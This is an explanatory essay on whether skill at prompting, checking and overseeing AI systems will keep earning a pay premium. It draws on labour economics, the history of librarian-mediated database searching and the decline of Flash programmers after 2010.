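# Will skill at prompting and checking AI stay scarce?

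## Three skills and what makes a skill scarce

Large language models produce text, code and analysis in response to a prompt, which is the instruction and any accompanying material a person gives them. They reached the general public in late 2022 with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Two people using the same model can get work of very different quality from it, and employers have begun to pay for the difference. The consulting firm PwC, in *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), analysed more than one billion job ads and put the average skill premium for AI skills at 62%. A skill premium is the extra pay a skill brings over similar work that does not need it.

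The pay premium for a skill can shrink even as the skill becomes more useful, because pay depends on how many people can do the work as well as on demand for it. A skill commoditizes when it becomes so widely available, from many people or from a tool, that it no longer earns a premium. It is hard to give one answer on whether "AI skills" are commoditizing, because the phrase covers at least three abilities. Elicitation is getting an AI system to produce the best work it can, by wording requests, supplying context and setting up tools. Checking is judging whether an output is correct and fit for its purpose. Oversight is watching what a system does, with the knowledge and authority to correct or stop it.

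### One tax adviser, three skills

Suppose a US tax adviser has a client who sold a house after living in it for some years and renting it out for others. The client wants to know how much of her profit is taxable, so the adviser asks an AI for a memo.

If he types only "is the sale of a house taxable?", he gets a general answer. He gets one he can use if he also supplies the purchase price, the dates when the client lived there and the depreciation she deducted as a landlord (a yearly allowance for wear on the building), and connects the model to a legal database. Part of this is tool-specific skill, which is knowledge of how one tool behaves, such as how much instruction the model needs and how to connect the database. Much of that loses its value when the next model comes out. But knowing that the dates and the depreciation matter is domain knowledge, in this case of tax, and it stays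 useful whatever tool he uses. Authority hardly matters here, because anyone with an account can ask.

The memo concludes that the whole profit is exempt. It is well written but wrong, because US law taxes the part of the profit that corresponds to past depreciation even when the rest is exempt. The adviser catches the mistake because he knows tax law, and he would have caught it in a junior colleague's memo too. Experience with the particular model helps a little, since he knows where to look first. A retired adviser with no licence and no position at the firm could check the memo just as well.

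By the next spring the firm is running an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. The agent collects clients' documents, fills in their returns and files them. The adviser no longer reads every return. He decides which ones need a person's approval, looks at samples and alerts, and halts the agent when something seems wrong. He still needs to recognise a wrong return, and he needs a fair amount of tool-specific skill to read the agent's logs and set its permissions. He also needs the power to stop it, even on the busiest filing day of the year. A junior who notices the same error in forty returns has checked them well, but that isn't oversight unless the junior can also stop the agent from filing.

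Of the three skills, elicitation relies most on knowledge of the tool. Checking is mostly domain knowledge, and oversight also requires authority, which people don't gain by practicing with the software. These proportions are a judgment and would differ in another trade, but they matter because tool knowledge, domain knowledge and authority become common at different speeds.

### Where the extra pay comes from

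In *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, the labour economist David Autor (2024) gives two conditions for expertise to pay: it must enable a valuable objective, and it must be scarce. *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?* (Autor and Thompson, 2024) illustrates the second condition with school crossing guards and air traffic controllers. Both keep people from being hit by moving vehicles, but median earnings are $36,370 for guards and $137,380 for controllers. Children's lives are worth as much as passengers', but controllers earn more because hardly anyone could start that job tomorrow, while nearly any adult could start as a crossing guard.

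How large a premium gets when demand jumps depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the amount of skilled work on offer grows when the wage rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers cut back their purchases of that work when the wage rises by 1%. The textbook chapter *Chapter 3 Quantification* derives a rule for prices in general, which applies to wages as the price of labour:

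percentage wage rise ≈ percentage demand shift ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose employers suddenly want 60% more of some skill at the old wage. Too few workers have it, so employers bid the wage up. Each 1% rise in the wage draws in some workers and puts off some employers, which narrows the gap by about as many percentage points as the sum of the elasticities of supply and demand. The wage stops rising when the gap closes.

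In this example, the demand elasticity is 1. Few people can switch into the work in the first months, so the supply elasticity is 0.5. The wage then rises by 60 ÷ 1.5, or 40%, and the amount of skilled work done rises by half as much, 20%. A few years later, people have had time to retrain, and the supply elasticity is 5. The wage is then 60 ÷ 6, or 10%, above where it started, and the amount of work is up by 50%. Three quarters of the initial raise has disappeared, even though demand never fell.

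The elasticities here are invented, and the rule is exact only for small shifts, so it gives only a rough answer for a shift of 60%. If both elasticities stay constant, the chapter's exact formula gives about 37% and 8%. Under either calculation, one would expect almost any new skill to earn a large premium soon after demand for it jumps, including a skill that will be ordinary in five years.

### How premiums end, and what keeps them going

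Learning is the best-documented way for a premium to shrink. In *The Decline of Non-Competing Groups*, Goldin and Katz (1995) found that American office workers, whose jobs generally required a high school diploma, earned almost twice as much as production workers in 1890 and about one and a half times as much by the late 1920s. High schools were the main reason. The supply of graduates relative to non-graduates grew by 16% in the twenty years to 1910, by 40% in the next ten and by 50% in the ten after that. New office machines also reduced the premium, because an ordinary graduate with a machine could replace an exceptionally able clerk. But the premium levelled off in the 1930s, when manufacturers began to want high school graduates too. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) traced much of the surge in the college premium after 1980 to slower growth in the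 supply of college-educated workers.

A tool can also absorb the skill, and the effect on pay and employment then depends on which part of the job the tool takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two groups of clerks whose routine work computers took over between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly the simple part, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving. Their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the harder part, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, since many more people could now do the job. The same pattern holds across the 303 occupations in the data. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting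 clerks may instead have fallen because each got more done and employers needed fewer of them.

The tax adviser could end up like either clerk. If AI drafts the memos and he spends his day finding the mistakes in them, his work will resemble the accounting clerk's. If AI gets the law right and he is left chasing clients for receipts, his work, and before long his pay, will resemble the inventory clerk's.

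Finally, a skill can stop being scarce because demand for it disappears. If an adviser is one of ten people in the country who understand an obscure tax, her skill is very scarce. If the legislature repeals the tax, it no longer is, because clients stop needing advice on it.

A long training period helps keep a skill scarce because it keeps the supply elasticity low for years. It protects workers better against competition from other people than against machines. Autor's example of "stranded expertise" is London's black-cab drivers, who spend years memorizing the city's streets even though satellite navigation now gives any driver a route.

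Constant change in a skill also keeps it scarce, because nobody's training stays complete. But this does more to keep the pay premium high than to help any one worker keep earning it. Deming and Noray (2018), in *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, found that the high initial return to applied degrees in science and engineering falls by more than half in the first decade of working life. They explain that workers learn new skills on the job while their old ones go out of date, a process that *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (Deming and Noray 2020) sets out as a model. In fast-changing fields, skills go out of date nearly as fast as workers learn new ones, so experience adds less to pay. Change also does little to keep a skill scarce if people can relearn it in a weekend, which may be true of much prompting technique.

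Law is the remaining protection. If only a licensed person may sign a tax return, the number of licences limits the supply of signers, and they can keep charging for a signature even after software can do the arithmetic. But the rule may not make them read the return carefully, and legislators can change the rule.

### Scarce and useful are different things

Literacy was once scarce and later became common. In eighteenth-century England, people who could read and write had opportunities that others lacked. In *Education and Skills during the First Industrial Revolution in England*, de Pleijt, Koschnick and Wallis (2026) matched school foundations to more than 350,000 apprenticeship records. A new school raised the local number of skilled artisans by about 10% in trades that needed reading, writing and mathematics, and had no effect on entry to other trades. To separate the effect of the schools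 from that of local prosperity, they used the fact that about 60% of the foundations and educational funds came from wills, so their timing depended on when a donor died.

Then nearly everyone learned. David Vincent, a historian of literacy, cites the Registrar General's figures for England and Wales: between 1841–45 and 1913, the share of husbands who could not sign the marriage register fell from 32.6% to 0.9%, and the share of wives fell from 48.9% to 1.0%. *Literacy and schooling, 1870–1914* (Sanderson, 2012) reports that literacy in Britain rose from 80% in 1870 to 97% by 1900, also judged by signatures, which are a lenient test of literacy.

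Employers no longer pay extra for the ability to read, but reading matters more than ever because people who can't read are shut out of most jobs. Elicitation could follow the same course. If it does, prompting will no longer earn extra pay, but everyone will need to know how to do it.

### Why ads and job titles mislead

The 62% figure needs some care because *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) cites much lower estimates from earlier studies. A 2025 study by Bone and colleagues found roughly 23% for AI skills, while Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues found around 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills in the UK and 5.8% for digital skills within the same role. These estimates are hard to compare, partly because they do not all measure the same thing. An employer who lists "AI skills" in a job ad may want someone to build machine-learning systems or someone to write prompts.

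According to *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information*, only 14% of American online job posts mention pay, and more than half of those give a range, which is wide on average. Posted pay is 40% above the official wage statistics in low-wage occupations and 20% below them in high-wage ones. Salary also leaves out benefits. In about ten million US vacancies, Castaneda and colleagues found that ads for AI jobs were more likely than comparable ads to offer remote work and parental leave.

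A deeper problem is that people who use a new tool differ from people who don't. In the 1990s economists found that workers who used computers earned considerably more. In *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke applied the same method to other equipment in three large German surveys and found large wage premiums for using pencils and for sitting down at work. These premiums reflect the fact that better-paid people tend to have desk jobs, not that pencils raise wages. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again* uses North American data that follow workers and their employers over time. It puts the computer premium at almost 4% and shows that ignoring differences between workers more than doubles the estimate.

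An experiment avoids this difficulty. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) varied the skills listed on CVs and had 1,725 professionals with hiring experience in the UK and the US compare them. AI skills improved a candidate's chances, most of all for software engineers, for whom a certificate from an online course raised the probability of an interview to as high as 72%. This is good evidence that recruiters want AI skills now, but it doesn't show whether people with those skills do better work or what recruiters will want in 2030.

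Job titles are no more reliable a guide. "Accounting clerk" was a job title in both 1980 and 2018, but the work changed a great deal in between. A title can also disappear while people keep doing the work under other names, as with "prompt engineer".

### Two forecasts

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, argues in *LLMs Reward Expertise* (2026) that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject of the prompt. His main example is a conversation between the mathematician Terence Tao and ChatGPT about a newly found counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when certain algebraic transformations can be undone. Tao writes short messages, picks the relevant idea out of a long reply, remarks that something looks more complicated than he had hoped, and almost never follows the model's suggestion about where to go next. Goedecke says he could not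 get to the same place even with unlimited use of the model, because copying Tao's style would not give him Tao's knowledge of mathematics. In his own work, he can likewise push a model much harder on code he knows well. He concludes that for many tasks the bottleneck is the human's ability to convey exactly what kind of solution is wanted, and that stronger models will not remove it.

Philip Su, who writes the newsletter Molochinations, expects the opposite. In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, Su (2026) recalls that two years earlier journalists were calling prompt engineering the durable profession of the future. They were right that engineers would write more prompts, but overlooked that models would improve until useful code no longer required skilled prompting. Su thinks people are now making the same mistake about "taste", the ability to decide what to build. Some use the word for whatever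 AI cannot do yet, so its meaning changes with every release. Others mean a knack for products that the public will love. Su grants that someone with the taste of Steve Jobs will become more valuable than ever, but argues that almost nobody has it, including most of the product managers who believe they do, and that people without it are no better than AI at choosing such products.

Goedecke and Su disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Tao's advantage is domain knowledge, which took him decades to acquire and earned him a living long before ChatGPT. Goedecke's example therefore supports paying mathematicians, but it is weak evidence for a separate premium on prompting. Su cites one failed forecast as a reason to expect another to fail, and doesn't measure whether AI already matches the judgment of a good product manager. Their main disagreement is about the gap between an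 expert and a novice who use the same model. Goedecke expects it to stay wide as models improve, while Su expects it to close for all but a few. Comparing experts' and novices' results with each new model would help settle this, but neither essay includes such a test.

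## Librarians who searched databases for other people

Decades before chatbots, researchers compared how experts and novices used online bibliographic databases, which are searchable indexes of published articles. From the 1970s into the 1990s, a doctor who wanted to know what others had published on a subject usually asked a librarian, who typed the question into the database in a command language and handed back a list of references. Librarians call this mediated searching. Their role was roughly the one prompt engineers later had, wording requests to a powerful system for people who didn't know how.

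Medical libraries began searching online early. The Medical Library Association's *MLA Milestones 1898-1998* dates the start to 1968, when nine libraries gained access to a medical index on a State University of New York network. MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles, began operating in 1971. Commercial services included Dialog, which Roger Summit started at the aerospace company Lockheed, and BRS, which grew out of the New York network, as Bjørner and Ardito recount in *An Interview with Jan Egeland*.

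According to Ojala (2023), in *Welcome Online Searcher*, librarians were almost the only people who could afford online database services when the trade magazine *ONLINE* first appeared in January 1977. They also had to persuade their managers that the subscriptions were worth the money. There were no personal computers, and a terminal reached the database over a telephone line, usually at 300 baud, or about 30 characters a second. A reference with a 1,500-character abstract took about 50 seconds to arrive, and forty took over half an hour of paid time on the line.

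### What the searcher knew

A search began with an interview, because people rarely ask a librarian for exactly what they need. Someone who wants "something on medical librarians' jobs" may be writing a thesis and need every article since 1970, or may need two good ones by the afternoon. The interview remained part of the work after librarians stopped connecting to databases by telephone line. *Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences*, a recent attempt to standardize mediated searching, still treats engagement with the client as a separate stage, alongside a trial search to see how much literature exists.

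The searcher then translated the question into the database's controlled vocabulary. Indexers at the National Library of Medicine attach standard headings, called MeSH terms, to the articles in MEDLINE, so a searcher who knows the right heading can find an article whatever words its author used. A review of how medical librarians' work has changed, *Emerging roles of health information professionals*, used this query in PubMed, the free web version of MEDLINE:

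`("libraries, medical" [MeSH] AND "librarians" [MeSH]) AND "professional role" [MeSH]`

The Boolean operator AND keeps only the articles that carry all three headings. The query can find an article on hospital librarians who became teachers even if the article never uses the phrase "professional role", but it will miss that article if the indexer left off one of the headings. A searcher who wants to miss fewer articles adds synonyms joined by OR, and then has more irrelevant articles to weed out.

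Small errors in a query's logic can greatly change the results. For other databases, the same review gives the query `"health information professional" OR "medical librarian*" AND role`, where the asterisk stands for any ending. The two alternatives aren't in parentheses, so a system that processes AND before OR will return every article containing "health information professional", even those unrelated to roles.

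Much of this skill was specific to the tools. Each service had its own commands, and the magazine *ONLINE* published a chart of how to search particular fields on each one. Searchers formed user groups around the world. They also learned to control costs, chiefly by working out the query before dialling in. But they needed subject knowledge as well. *ONLINE* had separate columnists for medical, business and patent searching, since a searcher who knew nothing about patents could not tell which terms mattered.

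### Cheaper software, then free access

In 1986 the National Library of Medicine released Grateful Med, a $30 program that let people without training search MEDLINE from a personal computer. A search cost two or three dollars. Databases also came out on CD-ROM, and once a library had paid for the disc, extra searches cost nothing. On June 26, 1997, the National Library of Medicine made MEDLINE free on the web, with more than 9 million references from 3,800 journals. Web search engines then made it normal for people to search for almost anything themselves.

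Requests for librarians to run database searches fell sharply. *In defence of librarian-mediated searching*, by Maranda, Durando and colleagues, collects figures from several medical libraries. At Yale, mediated searches fell by 96% between 1986 and 1996. At Memorial University of Newfoundland, they fell from 1,754 in 1987/88 to 164 in 1998/99. At a University of Illinois health library in Peoria, they fell from 9% of the questions staff handled in 1990/91 to 0.2% in 2004/05.

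The Yale figure is the most informative because the whole fall came before MEDLINE was free on the web, so free access can't have caused it. Easier software and lower prices arrived together in those years, and the figures don't show which mattered more. Lessons in searching were probably not the main cause. Maranda and colleagues cite a study in which teaching people to search did not reduce the number of searches they asked librarians to do.

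Recruitment followed a similar course. *The rise and fall of the medical mediated searcher* (Atlas, 2000) analysed job advertisements from 1961 to 1996 in *MLA News*, the Medical Library Association's newsletter, to see whether libraries hired searchers as mediated searching grew, and what happened to those openings once users did their own searching. By the end of the period, users normally searched for themselves, and libraries were turning to other services and looking for other skills.

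Many librarians became teachers of searching, so fewer openings for searchers did not have to mean fewer librarians. At the Bracken Health Sciences Library of Queen's University in Ontario, where Maranda and colleagues worked, librarians did 32 searches for other people in 1998/99 and marked 472 student assignments, most of which involved searches. Five years later they marked 1,544. Marking a student's search takes much the same knowledge as doing one, so the librarians still used their skill, but they now spent much of the time checking other people's queries.

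### Did people search as well on their own?

An experiment at the University of Western Ontario tested this while searchers still paid for connection time. It involved 34 people with questions of their own and 22 professional searchers, at three academic and three special libraries. After a day's training, each of the 34 prepared three questions. They searched for the answer to one alone, gave one to a professional and worked on one with the professional, for a total of 102 searches.

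Users were most satisfied overall when they searched alone. Those searches also took the least total time, presumably because nobody had to arrange an interview, and scored highest on cost-effectiveness. But the searches that professionals did alone scored highest on effectiveness, cost the least in total and took the least time online. Users were most satisfied with the relevance of their results when they searched together with a professional. Each question was searched in only one of these three ways, so some of the differences may reflect the questions.

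In another experiment, novices, experienced users and librarians searched MEDLINE on the same clinical topics, and expert clinicians rated the retrieved articles. Librarians had better recall (the share of all relevant articles that a search finds) and precision (the share of the articles found that are relevant) than novices. Their precision was also better than that of experienced users, but their recall was not.

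This suggests that practice can close much of the gap, at least for people who search often enough. Many people don't, and Maranda and colleagues report that clinicians had no time to look for information, let alone learn how.

A doctor who switched from a librarian's search to her own gave up a better search, but the librarians' searches were also far from complete. Only 20% of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of the three searches on a topic. Suppose the three searches found 100 relevant articles between them. Even if all 20 shared articles appeared in every search, the searches would contain 80 + 60 = 140 relevant results in total. That is an average of about 47 each, less than half of what the three found together.

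For many purposes the loss hardly mattered. A doctor who wants to check a dose needs one reliable article, and she can usually tell when she has found it. But someone who needs every trial of a drug can't see which ones a search missed, and so may be satisfied with a bad result. Even so, users were not always satisfied. Maranda and colleagues cite a finding that health professionals who had received training were satisfied with their results only 66% of the time.

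Bracken's experience suggests that price and inconvenience kept some people away from better searches. The library did only 15 mediated searches in 2001/02. In May 2002 it dropped the small fee it had charged faculty and graduate students, and its contracts with nearby hospitals covered searches for their staff. Although PubMed was free throughout, mediated searches rose to 51 the next year, 513 in 2004/05 and 1,013 in 2006/07, before falling to 872.

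Maranda and colleagues link the growth to the hospital work. Their counts don't separate new clients from old ones, so we can't tell how much the fee had mattered. They are also librarians defending their own service. But a thousand requests a year are hard to explain if doctors already searched well enough for everything they needed. I think most users accepted a somewhat worse search because it was quick and they controlled it, and a minority of questions still justified asking a specialist.

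### Where specialists still search

Librarians still search databases for other people, mostly inside institutions that pay for the service. *Analysis of a librarian-mediated literature search service* covers 19,248 searches over ten years at one large health library system. *Expert Search Strategies* surveyed about 107 healthcare information professionals and found that 73% got their search requests mainly from within their own organisation. Respondents averaged nearly 17 years in the profession.

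Many libraries don't offer the service, though. When Maranda and colleagues surveyed Canada's 17 medical school libraries, 12 replied, and seven still searched for at least some users. Only two of the seven did more than 100 searches per librarian in 2007, or about two a week. The libraries without a service blamed short staffing, heavy workloads and low demand.

Specialists' role is most secure in systematic reviews, which try to gather all the studies on a question. A missed study can bias the result, so finding every relevant study matters much more than in everyday searching. The search also has to be repeatable, and authors often publish the full query, so others can find its mistakes.

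Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019), in *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, examined 137 reviews with a complete PubMed query and found some kind of error in 92.7% of them. That figure includes harmless repetition, such as listing a plural that an asterisk already covers, but 78.1% of the reviews had an error that could make the search miss relevant articles.

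Of the queries, 54.0% lacked synonyms, 49.6% lacked variant forms of a word, and only 1.5% misused AND or OR. Some errors came from quirks of the tool. At the time, PubMed ignored an asterisk inside quotation marks, so `"heart attack*"` did not find "heart attacks". Software can catch a mistake like that fairly easily, but it is harder to notice that the searcher has misidentified the concepts in the question, which happened in four of the reviews.

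Salvador-Oliván and colleagues measured the effect of search errors by running faulty and corrected parts of selected queries and counting the records each returned. This shows that the errors make searches miss articles, but not how often a missed article would have changed a review's conclusion. They could also check only the reviews that had published enough detail about their searches, and another 205 that searched PubMed gave only their concepts or a list of terms.

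It isn't certain that a librarian's help prevents such errors. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues cite earlier studies that link it to better queries and fewer errors, but teams that invite a librarian may be more careful in other ways too. They also cite a study of reviews from the Cochrane Library, widely considered the gold standard in medicine, in which 90.5% of the queries had an error. The two studies counted somewhat different errors, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but careful teams clearly make mistakes too. One remedy is to have a second searcher check the query against a standard checklist called PRESS before anyone runs it.

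The search system may no longer be the hardest part of the job. For *How do search systems impact systematic searching?*, a researcher interviewed 12 people who search for systematic reviews, with a median of nine years' experience. When asked what gave them trouble, many brought up other parts of the project before they mentioned the search systems.

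## Flash programmers after 2010

Programmers who specialized in Adobe Flash lost their work because clients stopped wanting the product, whereas librarians lost most of their searches because users began to do their own. Flash was a set of tools for building animations, games and advertisements for the web. Learning it took months or years, since a programmer had to master the ActionScript language as well as Adobe's design software. On April 29, 2010, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter announcing that iPhones, iPods and iPads would not support Flash.

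*The Death of a Technical Skill* (Horton and Tambe, 2020; later version 2025) tracks these programmers. The case is useful to economists because demand for the skill fell for a reason that had little to do with the people who had it. Many observers thought the technical arguments in the letter were a pretext, and that Apple wanted control over what ran on its devices. The outcome wasn't obvious to everyone, and four months after the letter the *Wall Street Journal* reported rising demand for Flash workers. But Android also dropped built-in support, and in 2017 Adobe announced that it would end its own support by the end of 2020.

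The data come from a large online labour market where employers post projects and freelancers apply for them. Employers label each project with the skills it needs, and a digital punch clock records the hours. These records give hourly pay and hours worked for Flash specifically, whereas official statistics group Flash programmers with all other software developers.

### Fewer jobs at the same pay

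Between 2010 and 2015 the number of Flash openings on the platform fell by more than 80%. The number of applicants per opening stayed in line with that for PHP, a web programming language that remained popular, even though one would expect out-of-work Flash programmers to compete for the remaining jobs and bid down pay. Employers found it no easier than before to fill a Flash job, and they paid the people they hired about the same, relative to PHP.

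The amount of Flash work and the number of people doing it both fell. Soon after the letter, more freelancers were leaving Flash than entering it, even though openings were still roughly level, and departures peaked about five months after the announcement. The number of active Flash workers fell faster than total Flash hours, so the average for those who stayed rose from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60.

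If the weaker programmers left, the average wage could stay flat even while every remaining programmer took a pay cut. Horton and Tambe therefore followed individuals. They matched 1,397 freelancers who had done some Flash work before the letter with 1,342 who had done none but had similar pay, hours, earnings, job applications and time on the platform. Then they compared how each group's results changed after April 2010. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the platform's growth. The two groups' results had moved together before the letter, which makes the comparison more believable.

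The estimated effect on hourly pay, across all the work these people did, was almost exactly zero. The Flash group as a whole worked about 10% fewer hours. The estimates imply that someone who had worked only in Flash worked about 20% fewer hours and sent about 10% more applications. The losses in hours are less precisely estimated than the effect on pay, but at an unchanged hourly rate, a freelancer who works 20% fewer hours earns 20% less.

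Some of the programmers also remember their pay differently. In 2017, Horton and Tambe surveyed 186 former Flash developers still on the platform. About half said their hours on Flash projects had fallen significantly, and about 30% said the same of their Flash wages.

### Learning as part of the pay

Under ordinary supply and demand, a collapse in demand for a skill lowers pay unless workers can switch to other work at almost no cost. Flash programmers couldn't, because experience in Flash raised their pay on other kinds of project by less than experience in the skills those projects needed did.

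Horton and Tambe explain the flat wage by what workers expected to learn. A programmer who takes a Flash project gets paid and also gets practice, which makes her faster and lets her charge more on later Flash projects. In early 2010 this practice was part of her compensation. After Apple's letter she could expect fewer later projects, so the practice was worth less. A Flash job at $50 an hour became a worse offer than a $50 job using a tool that was likely to stay in demand. She could ask for more money or go elsewhere. People choosing their first tool had even more reason to avoid Flash, because practice was a larger part of what they stood to gain. The number of Flash programmers therefore fell along with the number of jobs, and employers who still needed Flash had no surplus of programmers that would let them bargain wages down.

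A two-period model in the paper shows how large this effect could be. Suppose experienced programmers earn $50 an hour with any tool, and beginners, who get 80% as much done, earn $40. A beginner who picks a tool with a future earns $40 in the first half of her career and $50 in the second. If she picks Flash, she has to start over as a beginner when it disappears, so she earns only $40 in the second half. That costs her $10 an hour later on, or $9 in today's terms if she values a future dollar at 90 cents. Flash must therefore pay her $49 now instead of $40, which corresponds to $61.25 for an experienced worker. In general:

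required rise in the Flash wage = β × (1 − y) ÷ y

Here y is a beginner's output as a share of an experienced worker's, and β is the present value of a future dollar. In the example, the rise is 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 22.5%.

The wage rises like this only while employers still need some beginners. If demand drops so far that experienced workers can meet it alone, employers don't have to attract beginners, and the rate can fall as low as $40. Below that, experienced workers would do better to start again with another tool. So the model explains why pay need not fall when a skill is dying, but it doesn't predict that pay will stay flat. Horton and Tambe think Flash fits the small-shock case, because some newcomers kept arriving. The 80% fall was large, but it took five years, and a two-period model can't represent workers leaving gradually.

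The survey gives more direct evidence that workers accept lower pay to learn. Programmers said that when a skill was new to them, they bid about 40% below the market rate on average. One called it a "pretty good deal" to earn anything at all while learning.

Ordinary employees make a similar trade for less money. *Paying to Program?*, by Tambe, Ye and Cappelli, compared IT workers' stated target wages with the systems their employers used. It found that much of the value workers see in new systems comes from the skills they learn on the job, mainly if they are young and their employer encourages learning. According to NBER's summary of the paper, *Chance to Work with Emerging IT Helps Firms Recruit* (2019), companies that invest in emerging systems can hire at 2–4% lower cost, or about 5% lower if they emphasize skill development. Within the same company, people who use the new systems are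 as much as 20% more likely to leave, as one would expect if they had accepted lower pay for skills they could sell elsewhere.

### Who moved quickly

Learning a new skill is worth more to people who have longer left to use it. Horton and Tambe did not know the freelancers' ages, so they estimated them from the year each one finished school and split the group into thirds by age. In the youngest third, pay and hours held steady or rose relative to those of similar programmers outside Flash, though these workers had to send more applications. The oldest third lost both pay and hours. The effect on average pay was therefore zero partly because gains and losses cancelled out.

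The bids fit the same explanation. After the letter, younger and middle-aged programmers asked for more on Flash projects than on other projects, as if they wanted compensation for spending time on a tool with no future. The oldest third asked for about the same on both. The published version of *The Death of a Technical Skill* concludes that a declining technology is left with fewer and older workers. Horton and Tambe suggest that employers with old systems to maintain might do well to hire older workers, who mind less that the technology has no future.

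A second skill also helped. Flash programmers who also listed HTML5, the web standard that took over much of what Flash had done, worked more hours after the letter. Those who knew C++ or Java earned more per hour than those who didn't. Programmers whose listed skills were mostly other Adobe products kept their hourly rate but lost hours. The comparison is rough because the freelancers listed their own skills and didn't indicate how good they were at them.

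Most people who moved learned new skills. In the survey, over 60% said this had been important to their adjustment, while about 35% said the same of relying on existing skills. They learned mainly on paid projects and from online forums, and rated classrooms well below both. On average, they felt ready to bid on a project when they were about 66% comfortable with the technology.

The hourly rate for Flash programmers held steady while the work disappeared, so the rate alone gave little sign of the decline. The earlier warning was that more people were leaving Flash than entering it. The same could happen with any tool-specific skill, including techniques for prompting a particular AI model. A steady or rising rate may mean that employers want the skill, or that people have sensibly stopped learning it. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) gives the programming language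 COBOL as an example of an old skill that can pay well for years after it falls out of favour.

### The race between learning and obsolescence

Deming and Noray measured how often skills come and go across the American economy, using 22.7 million online job ads from 2007 and 2019. A skill counted as new if at least 1,000 ads listed it in 2019 and it had been absent, or 20 times rarer, in 2007. It counted as old if at least 1,000 ads listed it in 2007 and it had since vanished or become a fifth as common. Flash and ActionScript both counted as old. Among 2019 ads from employers that had advertised the same occupation in 2007, about 29% listed at least one new skill. The share was 47% for computer and mathematical jobs and under 20% for jobs in education or law.

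They also gave each occupation a score for its overall rate of change. For every skill, they took the share of the occupation's ads that mentioned it in each year, found the difference, ignoring whether the share rose or fell, and added up the differences. If Flash drops from 30% of web designers' ads to none and HTML5 rises from none to 50%, the two changes add 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 to the score. Computer occupations scored 4.8 and schoolteachers scored 1.6, compared with an average of 3.0. The measure probably understates change in licensed professions, because a hospital doesn't need to ask for a skill that every medical school now teaches.

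Experienced technical workers faced this turnover as much as beginners did. About 41% of ads for computer and engineering jobs asked for new skills, whether the job was entry-level or required twelve years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29% for entry-level jobs and 24% for jobs requiring four or more years' experience.

Deming and Noray turn this into a simple model of earnings:

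earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

H is what a worker learned in school, a is what she learns each year on the job, and w is what the career pays per unit of skill. The last factor is obsolescence, where Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year.

For example, two graduates leave school with 10 units of skill and learn one more each year. One enters a slow-changing career that starts at $50,000 and has a Δ of 2%. The other enters a fast-changing career that starts at $70,000 and has a Δ of 3%. After ten years, each has learned another 10 units, but obsolescence has removed 18% of the total in the slow career and 26% in the fast one. The first graduate now earns about $81,700 and the second about $103,200, so the second graduate's pay lead has shrunk from 40% to 26%.

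Real earnings follow a similar pattern. In US survey data from 2009 to 2017, graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than those in most other subjects early in their careers, and 33% more by age 50. The premium for business graduates fell from around 38% to 20%. This decline is gentler than the halving within ten years reported in the 2018 version of Deming and Noray's paper. In the published version, people with other degrees who work in technical jobs do see their premium halve within a decade, from nearly 40% to 20%. Computer science and engineering graduates who work outside technical jobs see their advantage grow with age, so the loss seems to come from the work rather than the degree.

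The survey compares people of different ages and doesn't follow anyone through a career, so its results might simply reflect a worse education among older engineers. But in earlier decades, young technical workers' pay advantage over older ones rose from almost nothing in the mid-1970s to 24% in the mid-1980s, when personal computers were changing these jobs fastest, then fell to 8% by the late 1990s. A steady difference in education between generations would not cause that rise and fall.

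Among computer science and engineering graduates who work full-time, 59% hold computer or engineering jobs at age 26 and 41% do at age 50. Moves into management account for most of the difference. These exits help explain why employers have long complained of a shortage of technical workers. Deming and Noray attribute the apparent shortage to technological change. Because this change keeps creating skills that few people have yet and devaluing the ones they do have, a field can be short of skilled people for decades even though no single skill in it stays valuable for long.

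Horton and Tambe point out that if workers want extra pay to use a dying tool, a company can't escape the competition for talent by staying a few years behind in technology. In a presentation comparing workers' résumés with firms' job postings, Agrawal, Kim and Tambe report that the mismatch between what firms want and what workers offer is largest for new and very old technologies, and smallest for those in between.

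### Freelancers and other workers

The platform seems to track demand for technical skills fairly well. Horton and Tambe checked this with FBML, a short-lived language for building Facebook applications, rather than Flash, because Google searches for "Flash" mostly concern the superhero. FBML job postings on the platform, Google searches for FBML and questions about it on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow rose and fell together.

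Other workers may not be able to adjust as easily. Freelancers on the platform take short projects, so they can try a new skill without quitting a job, and an employer risks little by hiring a beginner. Most of the "Flash programmers" in the study were also not really specialists. Half had spent less than about 13% of their recorded hours on Flash, though the true share was probably higher because some employers didn't label their projects. And Flash was a small part of a huge programming market, so people who left it could find other programming work without pushing down pay there.

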